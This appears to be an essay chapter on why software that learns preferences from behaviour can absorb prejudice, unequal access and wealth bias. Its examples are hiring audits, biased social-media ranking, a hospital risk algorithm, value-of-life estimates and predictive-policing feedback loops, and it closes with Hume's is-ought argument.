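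In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for applicants with white names. For applicants with Black names, the rate rose only from 6.19% to 6.70%, an increase that could be due to chance. The same formula gives a good résumé a weight of 0.26 in the first group and 0.08 in the second, as if employers cared less about quality in Black applicants.

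The usual theories do not explain well why recruiters gave little weight to Black applicants' qualifications. An employer who uses race to guess at skills he can't see should find evidence of a Black applicant's skill especially reassuring, and one who dislikes Black workers gives up more by rejecting a better one. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that busy recruiters may simply stop reading when they reach a Black name. In that case, the low weight reflects what the recruiters failed to read, much as the shopper in Freedman's example never noticed the cheaper peanuts. This is conjecture, since nobody watched the recruiters at work. The experiment also measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, and could suggest race only through a name.

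### A larger audit

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a similar but much larger experiment, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. In their logistic model, which has the same form as the noisy-choice formula for two options, a Black name has a weight of −0.115, about a quarter the size of the weight from the Boston and Chicago experiment.

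The two experiments covered different kinds of employer, so their results do not show that discrimination fell by three quarters. Kline and colleagues think that very large companies may be less biased than others. They also suggest that the high overall contact rate in their experiment may explain why the gap is proportionally small.

Discrimination also varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Sex had almost no effect on average, with a weight of less than 0.001, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A program that pooled all the applications would therefore wrongly model many employers as indifferent to an applicant's sex.

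Kline and colleagues measured unequal treatment "however motivated", so their results do not show how many of these employers resemble Frank, Grace or Helen. They found larger racial gaps in industries where workers deal with people a lot, as one would expect if some companies were deferring to their customers' prejudices. In that case, the reward function would record what the customers want. The gaps were much smaller at companies that handled their callbacks centrally. This suggests that hiring procedures affect the gap, and that not every gap comes from a settled wish to exclude Black workers. But companies that already wanted to treat applicants equally may also be the ones that centralise.

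Software now screens millions of applicants and can produce its own disparities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports on research from Stanford, Chapman and elsewhere. More than a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. This figure isn't comparable with the gaps between randomly assigned names, because real applicants may differ in ways other than race.

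### Learning from snap decisions

If some prejudice is like Grace's, software should learn more of it from behaviour that people give little thought to. This prediction draws on extensive psychological research suggesting that stereotypes and gut reactions work quickly, and that people can restrain them if they have the time and attention. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in *Automating Automaticity*.

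In their model, a user decides whether to click on a post:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u × (1 − b × g)))

Here u is how much the user values the post, and g is 1 if the post's author belongs to another group and 0 if the author belongs to the user's own. The number b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose u = 2. The user clicks on the post 88% of the time if it comes from her own group. If it comes from another group, she clicks 86% of the time when she chooses slowly (b = 0.1) and 73% of the time when she chooses quickly (b = 0.5). A program that ignored the bias would infer from the fast clicks that the post is worth 1 to her instead of 2.

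The formula oddly implies that prejudice makes people more likely to click on out-group posts they would rather skip. If u is −2, a bias of 0.5 raises the chance of a click from 12% to 27%. Deducting a fixed amount for every out-group post would avoid this and still give the prediction that Agan and colleagues wanted to test.

A ranking program can make the bias worse in two ways. It has to predict clicks on new posts from their recorded features, so if users are biased against some out-group posts, it may rank all out-group posts lower, even for users without that bias. Ranking also turns small differences in click rates into large differences in position. If two sets of films are alike except that people click on one set 18.1% of the time and the other 18.0%, a program that ranks by predicted clicks will put every film in the first set above every film in the second.

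Agan and her co-authors first tried the idea on 981 Americans, who each chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned these names at random. They gave some participants 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. They gave the others five minutes, warned them that this was not much, and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

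Participants with plenty of time were about one percentage point more likely to choose a film if its recommender shared their race or gender, a difference that may have been due to chance. Under time pressure the difference was about three points, compared with an overall rate of choosing a film of roughly 19%. The researchers then trained one ranking program on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same new users. On average, the program trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place above.

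A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. The men showed no significant preference for their own group in either condition, and time pressure made no detectable difference. Yet the programs trained on their choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher in the rushed condition and 1.9 places higher in the other. Agan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can show a bias too faint to detect in the choices. The film example shows why this is possible, but a ranking would magnify a chance difference in the same way.

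The team also tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. In a third experiment, 757 participants, again all white men, chose films under time pressure. Some saw the films in random order, and the others saw them in an order set by the program trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. Participants favoured own-group films by less than one percentage point with the random order and by about four points with the program's order. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because the out-group's films are harder to find and people are less likely to choose them when they find them.

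### Two Facebook audits

The researchers then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. A survey of 300 people indicated that users think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The researchers therefore expected more bias in News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, than in People You May Know, which suggests new friends.

In 2020, researchers held video calls with 662 American Facebook users, who shared their screens. The users went through the first 60 posts in their feeds. For each post that came from a person, they rated how much they wanted to see it, from 1 to 7, and an interviewer noted the author's apparent race. About two thirds of the users also went through 60 friend suggestions. The researchers repeated the study in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The table gives the average number of places by which Facebook ranked users' own group higher, after allowing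 for their ratings.

| Audit | Users | Own-group advantage, in places | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, News Feed | 662 | 1.19 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| US, People You May Know | 436 | −0.24 | −0.7 to 0.2 |
| India, News Feed | 183 | 1.11 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| India, People You May Know | 172 | 0.15 | −0.5 to 0.8 |

News Feed favoured people's own group in both the United States and India, but the team found no detectable bias in People You May Know. The advantage in News Feed was small, at one place in 60, and in India it made no significant difference to which posts reached the top ten. But users' ratings showed almost no preference for their own group. Among the posts that American users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from people of their own race, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds. In a subgroup of about a hundred users, the figure was 59.9% for the ten posts they had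 most recently reacted to or commented on. A program that learned from those reactions would infer a stronger preference for one's own race than users reported.

The contrast between the two Facebook algorithms is weaker evidence than it appears. For friend suggestions, the interviewers asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user would like to add them, so we can't tell from the audit whether these suggestions match what users want. The American participants were also young, and about 40% were Asian. When Agan and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the population, the estimated bias in friend suggestions became 0.35 places, give or take about 0.9, so a bias as large as News Feed's remains possible.

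Users may also have concealed their prejudices when they rated posts. Agan and colleagues reply that the same people would then have distorted their answers about friend suggestions too. This isn't very convincing, because people have little reason to be embarrassed about saying that a stranger looks unfamiliar. Their better reply is that participants did not know the study was about race. When the team asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race.

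An outside audit also can't establish why Facebook ranks posts as it does. The software may respond to how close two friends are, which a rating of a single post could miss, and people's closest friends often share their race. The bias remained when the researchers excluded posts from relatives, so family ties can't fully explain it, but close friendships still might.

The team has since registered a plan for a larger laboratory experiment, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, with 3,200 white men, some of whom would get only one minute to choose (Agan, 2025). The shorter limit makes sense because people in the first experiment's rushed condition used less than four of their five minutes on average. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

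Agan and colleagues suggest surveying some users about what they want and correcting the rankings where their answers differ from their clicks. This would help Grace, who would be glad to have her snap judgments corrected. But it assumes that her considered answers should count for more than her clicks, and it works only if those answers are free of the prejudice. The researchers acknowledge that slow, deliberate choices can be prejudiced too.

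### Prejudice that people stand by

Frank would make the same choices if he had all day to think, and a survey of his preferences would also give 0.44. If a machine's purpose is to satisfy people's preferences, his preference seems to count along with a Black applicant's wish for a job. Suppose 60 of his colleagues share his preference and would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from keeping her out, while she would gain 40 from being hired. A machine that simply adds these up would reject her.

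Some utilitarians who are willing to count every preference reply that this sum leaves out her humiliation, the discouragement of other Black workers, and the chance that her colleagues would lose their prejudice by working with her. They may well be right, and including these effects would usually reverse the result. But the fuller sum still makes her claim to fair treatment depend on how many people dislike her, and she might lose the job if enough of her colleagues were prejudiced. If only 30 were, she would get the job even on the original sum.

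The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that antisocial preferences like these should not count at all. His examples were sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences out of goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot require helping him to hurt another. The prejudiced colleagues' other preferences, such as those for good pay and safe work, would still count. Removing the 60 units that come from their prejudice leaves only the applicant's 40, so she gets the job.

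But it is hard to say which preferences are antisocial. A Black applicant who resents an employer for turning her away, and wants to see it fined, has a hostile preference that many people would consider just. Frank may truthfully say that he wishes Black people well and just feels more at ease with white colleagues, so his preference fits Harsanyi's list less easily than hers does.

In the same year, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a different distinction, between personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. He argued that counting external preferences undermines the utilitarian promise to treat everyone as equals. For example, two candidates, one Black and one white, might each gain 1 unit of happiness from getting a job, while 20 bystanders would each gain 0.1 units if the white candidate got it.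 The total then favours the white candidate by 3 units to 1, and the Black candidate loses because other people think less of him.

Frank's wish to feel at ease is about his own life, so it looks like a personal preference. Dworkin discussed a similar case, in which white law students prefer to study with other white students. Such a preference is personal in form but depends on an external preference, a view about the standing of Black people, and Dworkin thought that in practice nobody could separate the two. He argued for individual rights that protect people from decisions likely to rest on external preferences, rather than for officials trying to filter preferences one by one. This is a sensible answer to a shortage of evidence, and a machine with only a record of callbacks is even less able than an official to separate personal preferences from external ones.

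The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting an external preference once does not count anyone twice, and that ignoring it means ignoring part of what somebody wants. Dworkin's rule also excludes generous preferences. If white employees want Black applicants to be treated fairly, that is a preference about what others get, so the rule would exclude it along with the bigoted ones. Harsanyi later accepted this consequence and proposed leaving out all external preferences, generous or bigoted, partly because people with many well-wishers would otherwise count for more.

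Dworkin replied to Hart by imagining a community where many people think a woman called Sarah should have her preferences counted twice. A utilitarian who acted on their view would abandon the rule that everyone counts equally while trying to apply it. The reply works well against counting preferences about whose interests should matter, which include much racial prejudice. It is less persuasive when someone merely hopes that a sick neighbour will recover.

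Any such rule has to come from outside the record of choices. In the résumé data, experience and a white name both help to predict whom employers will call, and nothing in the data indicates that an engineer should keep the first and delete the second. Helen's case would require a judgement even if her belief about group averages were true, because a program built only to predict productivity would use any true average that helped. American law forbids employers to act on such beliefs because legislators decided that people are entitled to equal treatment, a principle they did not find in employers' behaviour.

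An engineer could also try to learn the exclusion from data, by asking people which preferences a machine should ignore. Most Americans now say they disapprove of racial discrimination, so the survey would probably support the exclusion that Harsanyi and Dworkin wanted. In a town where most people shared Frank's view, the same survey would lead the machine to keep the 0.44.

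## Unequal access and purchasing power in the data

Even if everybody chose carefully and nobody was prejudiced, a record of behaviour could misrepresent whose interests matter. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 people who need a doctor this month. In the first, 800 can get to a clinic. In the second, where the buses are bad, only 300 can. A program that assigns doctors in proportion to visits will send 73% of the doctors to the first district. The visit records leave out the 700 people in the second district who couldn't reach a clinic, whereas the data in the commuting example at least included workers without cars, as people who didn't drive.

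Money also distorts the record, because people with more of it can spend more on what they want. Once somebody acts on the record, for example by moving doctors to the first district, the next record will probably contain even more visits there.

### Health spending in place of illness

American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give seriously ill people extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The product gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone in the top 45%.

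The records came from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015 and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The software did not use race, but among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

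The disparity arose because the manufacturer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and hospitals used this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The software's cost predictions were fair to both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicted their costs correctly was bound to underestimate how ill they were.

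Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in spending. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or to get time off work, even when they have insurance. Some doctors may treat Black patients worse, and some Black patients may distrust doctors. The study can't show how much each matters. Prejudice probably plays some part, but difficulty reaching a clinic would be enough to produce the same kind of error.

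To estimate how many Black patients the software had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the threshold with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is not an estimate of what better software would achieve, because the simulation relied on knowing how many conditions each patient had and never brought in a white patient from below the threshold, however ill.

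In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new programs on different targets. All three used the same records and left out race.

| What the program predicted | Black share of highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
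| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money, so the manufacturer had a reason to choose cost. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, fell by 84%.

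Under the new targets, people who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are, because a chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Everyone in the hospital study had insurance, so uninsured Americans would be missing from the data whichever target the manufacturer chose.

This was a prediction target, not a reward function, and nobody claimed that patients who cost less wanted less care. But a reward learner could easily make the corresponding mistake, as the program in the commuting example did when it ignored who had a car. Suppose two groups are equally ill and equally keen to see a doctor. One lives near the clinic and goes 60% of the time when ill, while the other lives two bus rides away and goes 40% of the time. A learner that ignored the journey would infer that the second group was less keen to see a doctor.

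The hospital software and this learner both treat something that depends on need and access as a measure of need alone. Both can still predict behaviour accurately. The researchers caught the error in the hospital because they could compare the spending with diagnoses and blood tests, but there is no similar test for how much somebody wants something.

### Wants weighted by wealth

A program that serves many people has to compare the strength of their wants. Choices alone don't provide a common scale, because they don't reveal each person's β. Money may seem to provide one, since it is in the same units for everyone. Economists often measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get it, and purchases provide plenty of evidence about this amount.

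The difficulty is that a dollar usually matters less to someone who has a lot of them. A common way to model this is to let the utility of an income be its natural logarithm, so that gaining or losing 1% of one's income matters equally to everyone. Suppose Rosa earns $10,000 a year and Simon earns $100,000. Their city can afford either a clinic near Rosa, which would be worth 0.05 units of utility to her, or a park near Simon, which would be worth 0.01 units to him. The most that either would pay, w, is the sum that would exactly cancel the benefit:

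ln(income) − ln(income − w) = benefit

Solving for w gives income × (1 − e^(−benefit)).

- For Rosa, w = 10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.05)), or about $500.
- For Simon, w = 100,000 × (1 − e^(−0.01)), or about $1,000.

A city that maximises willingness to pay will build the park, even though the clinic would do five times as much good. For small benefits, willingness to pay is roughly the benefit multiplied by the person's income, so Simon's wants count about ten times as much as Rosa's, although neither of them has made a mistake. Rosa's income is low every year, so her problem differs from that of the households in Mali, who were short of cash in particular weeks.

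The best defence of willingness to pay is that Simon could compensate Rosa. If the city builds the park and he pays her $600, she gains ln(10,600/10,000), or about 0.058 units, which is more than the clinic would have given her. Simon loses about 0.006 units from the payment and gains 0.01 from the park, so he is better off too. This is a good reason to build the park and make the payment, but Rosa gets nothing if the park is built without it.

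Economists who accept this often reply that taxes and benefits help poor people more effectively than choosing clinics over parks, and that most people will gain if the city applies the same rule to many projects. That may be true where taxes redistribute a lot, but elsewhere a poor district could lose on one project after another even though each decision looks efficient.

One could also object that the example assumes Rosa's 0.05 and Simon's 0.01 are on the same scale. Many economists have doubted that anyone can compare benefits between people this way. But adding up dollars doesn't avoid the comparison, since it treats a dollar as worth the same to both of them.

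### What workers accept for danger

The fiercest disputes about willingness to pay concern the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety affects which jobs people take and which products they buy, so economists look for the price people put on it. Suppose a job pays $1,000 more a year than a similar safe job and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. If 10,000 workers take such jobs, they earn an extra $10 million a year in total, and on average one of them dies each year from the added risk. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the combined price of many small risks, not the amount one worker would accept for certain death.

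The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who has produced many of these estimates, defends them because they come from workers' decisions about their own lives. The estimates have also helped to justify stricter safety rules. In the early 1980s, American officials wanted employers to label dangerous chemicals, but the rule looked too expensive because they had valued each death mainly by lost earnings. Viscusi recalculated the benefits using wages and job risks, which made them about ten times larger, and the rule went ahead.

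Critics doubt that wages reveal how much workers value their lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people often take dangerous jobs because they have families to support and few other offers. Workers may also not know how dangerous a job is. Viscusi's own research gives the critics some support. A 2003 study found that Black workers in the United States received less extra pay for danger than white workers did, apparently because the labour market offered them worse terms. Treating these wages as a measure of how much workers value their lives would mean concluding that Black workers valued theirs less.

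Applied person by person, the method would also make Simon's life worth about ten times as much as Rosa's, even if they feared death equally. In 1995, economists writing for the UN's climate panel similarly valued a death in a rich country at up to fifteen times a death in a poor one, and delegates from poor countries protested.

US agencies mostly avoid this by using one figure for everybody. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, sets the figure at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises it as prices and real incomes rise, so the official value of a life depends on the country's income rather than the individual's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to count children's lives at twice the adult value. It returned to one value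 for all ages in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

A single value seems right when the government pays for safety out of general taxes, but it is more awkward when people have to buy the safety themselves. A car part that lowers the driver's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,420 at the official figure. If a regulation adds that much to the price of every car, Simon may be glad of it, while Rosa might have preferred to spend the money on her teeth. Her willingness to pay is relevant here because she pays for the part, but it was a poor reason to deny her a clinic that others would fund.

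Refusing to put a price on life, as some critics prefer, doesn't guarantee that officials will give lives more weight. On 12 January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped giving a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that the agency said its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. The change came with a rule on gas turbines that will cost industry about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch. At the Department of Transportation's value for a life, preventing two deaths a year would more than cover that cost. The agency's assessment gives a dollar figure for the cost but none for the deaths, which makes it easy for a reader comparing the two to treat the deaths as worth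 nothing.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A library that buys books in proportion to past loans will buy few Polish books if it has few to lend, even if many Polish readers live nearby. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback most closely in predictive policing, where software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. This software, too, makes predictions and does not infer a reward, but its predictions affect the data it learns from next.

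The worry became prominent in 2016, when Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, a leading predictive policing product, against drug crime in Oakland, California. The software kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used the same data in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and only 7 in another that the researchers picked at random. Yet estimates based on a national survey of drug use implied about 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second. The police records differed by a factor of 87, and the estimated drug use by less than 1.6.

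Ensign and her co-authors explained why with a simple model. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, marked A or B for the area where it happened. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the area marked on it, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball with the same letter.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, the officer finds one crime every day, and the urn starts with two A balls and one B ball. The officer might then go to A three days in a row.

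| | A balls | B balls | Chance of going to A next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| After day 1 in A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| After day 2 in A | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| After day 3 in A | 5 | 1 | 83% |

The chance of this run is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or 40%. The officer also has a 10% chance of going to B on all three days, which would leave two A balls and four B balls and cut the chance of A to 33%.

Over time, the share of patrols going to A settles at a level that has nothing to do with crime. That level is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, whose shape here depends only on how many A and B balls there were at the start. With two A balls and one B ball, A has a 75% chance of getting most of the patrols in the long run and a 19% chance of getting more than 90% of them. The police never discover that the two areas are alike, because they see little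 of what happens in places they don't patrol.

The result is more extreme if crime differs even slightly. Ensign and colleagues proved that if a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance, B eventually gets all the patrols, whereas a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%. If A and B start with equal numbers of balls, B receives 52% of the new ones on average. This raises its share of patrols, which raises its share of new balls.

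This drift can take a very long time, though. If the areas start level and we ignore chance, B's records must grow by a factor of about 31 billion before it gets 90% of the patrols. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more and the software discards old records. In a simulation of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Patrols converged on the first area within 1,000 days, although its share of estimated drug use was only 56.7%.

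Police also learn about crimes from victims and witnesses, who can report them regardless of where officers are patrolling. If these reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries, and people report crime equally reliably in both areas, the model's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues found that PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they included reports, but the model suggests that the danger depends heavily on how much of the data comes from patrols.

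### What happened on real streets

Real-world evidence on feedback is mixed. The most reassuring study, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst chose the 20 small target areas on officers' maps. The study found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested.

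Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, but the random assignment makes the comparison hard to dismiss. The study compares an algorithm with an analyst, though, and the two could be equally biased. The algorithm also worked from reports of burglary and car theft, which mostly come from the public. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for software that learns from arrests or from offences that officers can choose to overlook.

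*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examines the effects of police patrols in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction changed the list of crimes behind its predictions, so officers received different target areas. PredPol kept calculating the old target areas in the background, which allowed a comparison of similar places with and without the instruction to patrol. The patrols reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. They may also have increased recorded traffic incidents, though the evidence is weaker.

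These two effects push the feedback in opposite directions. In the urn model, visiting an area can only add to its record. If patrols deter burglars, visits will reduce the number of burglaries that victims report, and software that learns from those reports will gradually send officers elsewhere. With traffic offences, more patrols may lead to more records and then to more patrols. Jabri also found that patrols widened the gap between Black and white arrests, because arrests of white people fell for serious violence and, it seemed, because arrests of Black people rose for traffic incidents.

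The direction of the bias can also vary. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol's algorithm learned from aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most of the simulations when it learned from all crimes. Traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recent crime has been densest, had feedback problems too. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias tended to grow faster. The simulation treats police records as a complete list of crimes and assumes that patrols deter nobody, so it is better evidence that the direction of the bias can change than of what would happen in Baltimore.

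Outside the laboratory, The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between targeted and untargeted neighbourhoods. This doesn't prove that feedback caused the differences, since crime may really differ between the neighbourhoods. PredPol has told its critics that the algorithm doesn't use data on race, but this is a weak defence because the hospital software didn't use race either.

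Police departments have also lost interest in predictive policing for other reasons. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 and that a randomised trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

### Reweighting the record

An engineer might reply that these are all sampling problems, which statisticians solved long ago by giving more weight to whatever the data underrepresents. Ensign and her co-authors propose a correction of this kind. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the police should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Suppose officers find a crime on half of their visits to each area. In 100 days they find 45 crimes in A and 5 in B, and the correction leaves 4.5 in each. In the simulations, this brought the urn back to the true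 crime rates, and it appeared to do the same for PredPol.

The correction accounts for where officers go but not for which offences they record. If A and B have equal crime, but officers record every offence they see in A and only half of those they see in B, the corrected figures will show twice as much crime in A. Reports from the public have similar gaps. Semsar and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá by Akpinar and others, in which districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of their actual crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once recorded crime no longer tracks true crime.

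People who are missing from the data altogether are even harder to account for. In the district with bad buses, one could count each of the 300 patients 3.3 times to represent all 1,000, but the figure of 1,000 would have to come from outside the clinic's records. The 300 may also differ from the 700 who stayed at home, perhaps because they are richer or have more urgent symptoms. If nobody from the district had reached the clinic, this correction would be impossible.

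The obvious weight for wealth is one divided by income. Each of Rosa's dollars would then count ten times as much as each of Simon's, so her $500 would outweigh his $1,000 and the city would build the clinic. This weight follows from logarithmic utility if a unit of benefit matters equally whoever receives it. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, each of Rosa's dollars should count a hundred times as much as each of Simon's. People's choices about risk can offer some evidence of how quickly that value falls, but they can't settle the moral question of whether a benefit to a poor person deserves extra weight because she is badly off.

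Policing needs a similar judgement, even with perfect data. Ensign and colleagues aim for their correction to give each area a share of the police equal to its share of the crime. Semsar and colleagues also consider a standard under which Black and white neighbourhoods receive equal shares of police on average. If one neighbourhood has 80% of the crime and another has 20%, they would get 80% and 20% of the officers under the first standard, but half each under the second. Some researchers hope to learn such standards from demonstrations of fair decisions, but somebody would still have to choose which decisions to demonstrate.

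It is unclear whether a neighbourhood should want more police patrols. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the focus on racial bias has obscured how a city should share out the benefits and burdens of predictive policing. Some residents may want more patrols to protect them from burglars, while others may want fewer because they expect to be stopped and searched. If the corrected data indicates that an area has had fewer patrols than its crime rate would justify, a city that regards patrols mainly as protection will send more, but one that regards them mainly as a burden may not.

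## From what people prefer to what they should value

Even if a program infers exactly what somebody wants, that doesn't show he should get it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, imagine a shopper looking at a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to him. He can buy it and gain $30, or steal it and risk a penalty that to him is equivalent to losing $100. If the shop catches one thief in ten, stealing gains him an average of $60 − 0.1 × $100 = $50, so he steals.

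If a shoplifter knows his options and makes no errors, a program that watches him might infer his rewards correctly. Arnold and colleagues warn that a machine trained this way will learn to shoplift too. Whether it does depends on how its designers use the inferred rewards, which would also help a security firm decide where to put its cameras. The shoplifter's preferences don't determine whether a machine should copy him, help him or stop him.

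A system with this much information about everyone would still have only facts about people. Any conclusion about what they should want, or what anyone should do for them, would require a further premise.

### Hume's argument and the missing premise

In 1739, David Hume noted that writers on morality would begin with claims about what is the case, such as the existence of God or some observation about human affairs, and then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses something new, Hume thought they should explain how it could follow from premises that did not contain it.

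In modern logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Consider a town where nine residents in ten want the council to turn away a group of refugee families:

1. Most residents prefer that the council turn the families away.
2. So the council ought to turn the families away.

A resident could accept the first statement and reject the second without contradicting herself, so the argument is invalid. It becomes valid if we add a bridge premise, which connects facts with what ought to be:

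1. Most residents prefer that the council turn the families away.
2. The council ought to do what most residents prefer.
3. So the council ought to turn the families away.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must now reject a premise, and the second is the obvious one to question. A bigger survey would not help to defend it, because a finding that most residents also believe the majority should get its way would be just another fact about the residents. Plans to align machines with human preferences usually rely on a broader bridge premise, that what people prefer ought to be promoted, and no record of preferences can support that premise either.

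### Prior's counterexamples

In 1960 the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior argued that one can derive an "ought" from an "is" by logic alone. One of his examples leads to a dilemma built from two valid arguments.

- **First argument.** Tea is popular in England. So either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- **Second argument.** Tea is not popular in England. Either tea is popular in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

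Hume's principle seems to fail whether or not the either-or sentence is a moral claim. If it is, the first argument derives a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, the second derives one from two premises that are not moral.

But the first argument gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone, and philosophers have tried to explain exactly why. Pigden points out in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that the argument would still be valid if "are hedgehogs" replaced "ought to be shot" in its conclusion. Pigden had proved in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989) that moral words can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument without appearing in its premises only if they can be replaced in this way. Replacing them in the conclusion of the second argument would make it invalid, but its either-or premise already contains "ought".

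This proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog". Gerhard Schurz treats it as a logical word, like "and" or "not", and gets a similar result. If the fact about tea entails that either tea is popular or New Zealanders ought to be shot, it also entails that either tea is popular or they ought not to be shot, so neither conclusion can guide anyone.

### Changing the ideals and keeping the facts

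In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, the philosopher Gillian Russell considers all the ways the world could be and marks some of them as ideal. Something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if we can turn it from true to false just by changing which worlds we mark as ideal.

Applied to the town, the test looks like this.

| The only ideal world is one where | Most residents want the families turned away | The council ought to turn the families away |
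|---|---|---|
| the council turns the families away | True | True |
| the council takes the families in | True | False |

The residents want the same thing in both rows. In the second row the premise is true but the conclusion is false, so the premise does not entail the conclusion. Adding more detail about people's preferences could not make the argument valid, because even a complete account of them would stay the same when the ideals changed.

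The definition in an earlier version of this approach, by Russell and Greg Restall, did not count "Every citizen ought to vote" as normative, as Vranas (2010) objected in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*. The newer definition is broader because it counts a sentence as normative if a change of ideals can make it false in at least one case where it was true.

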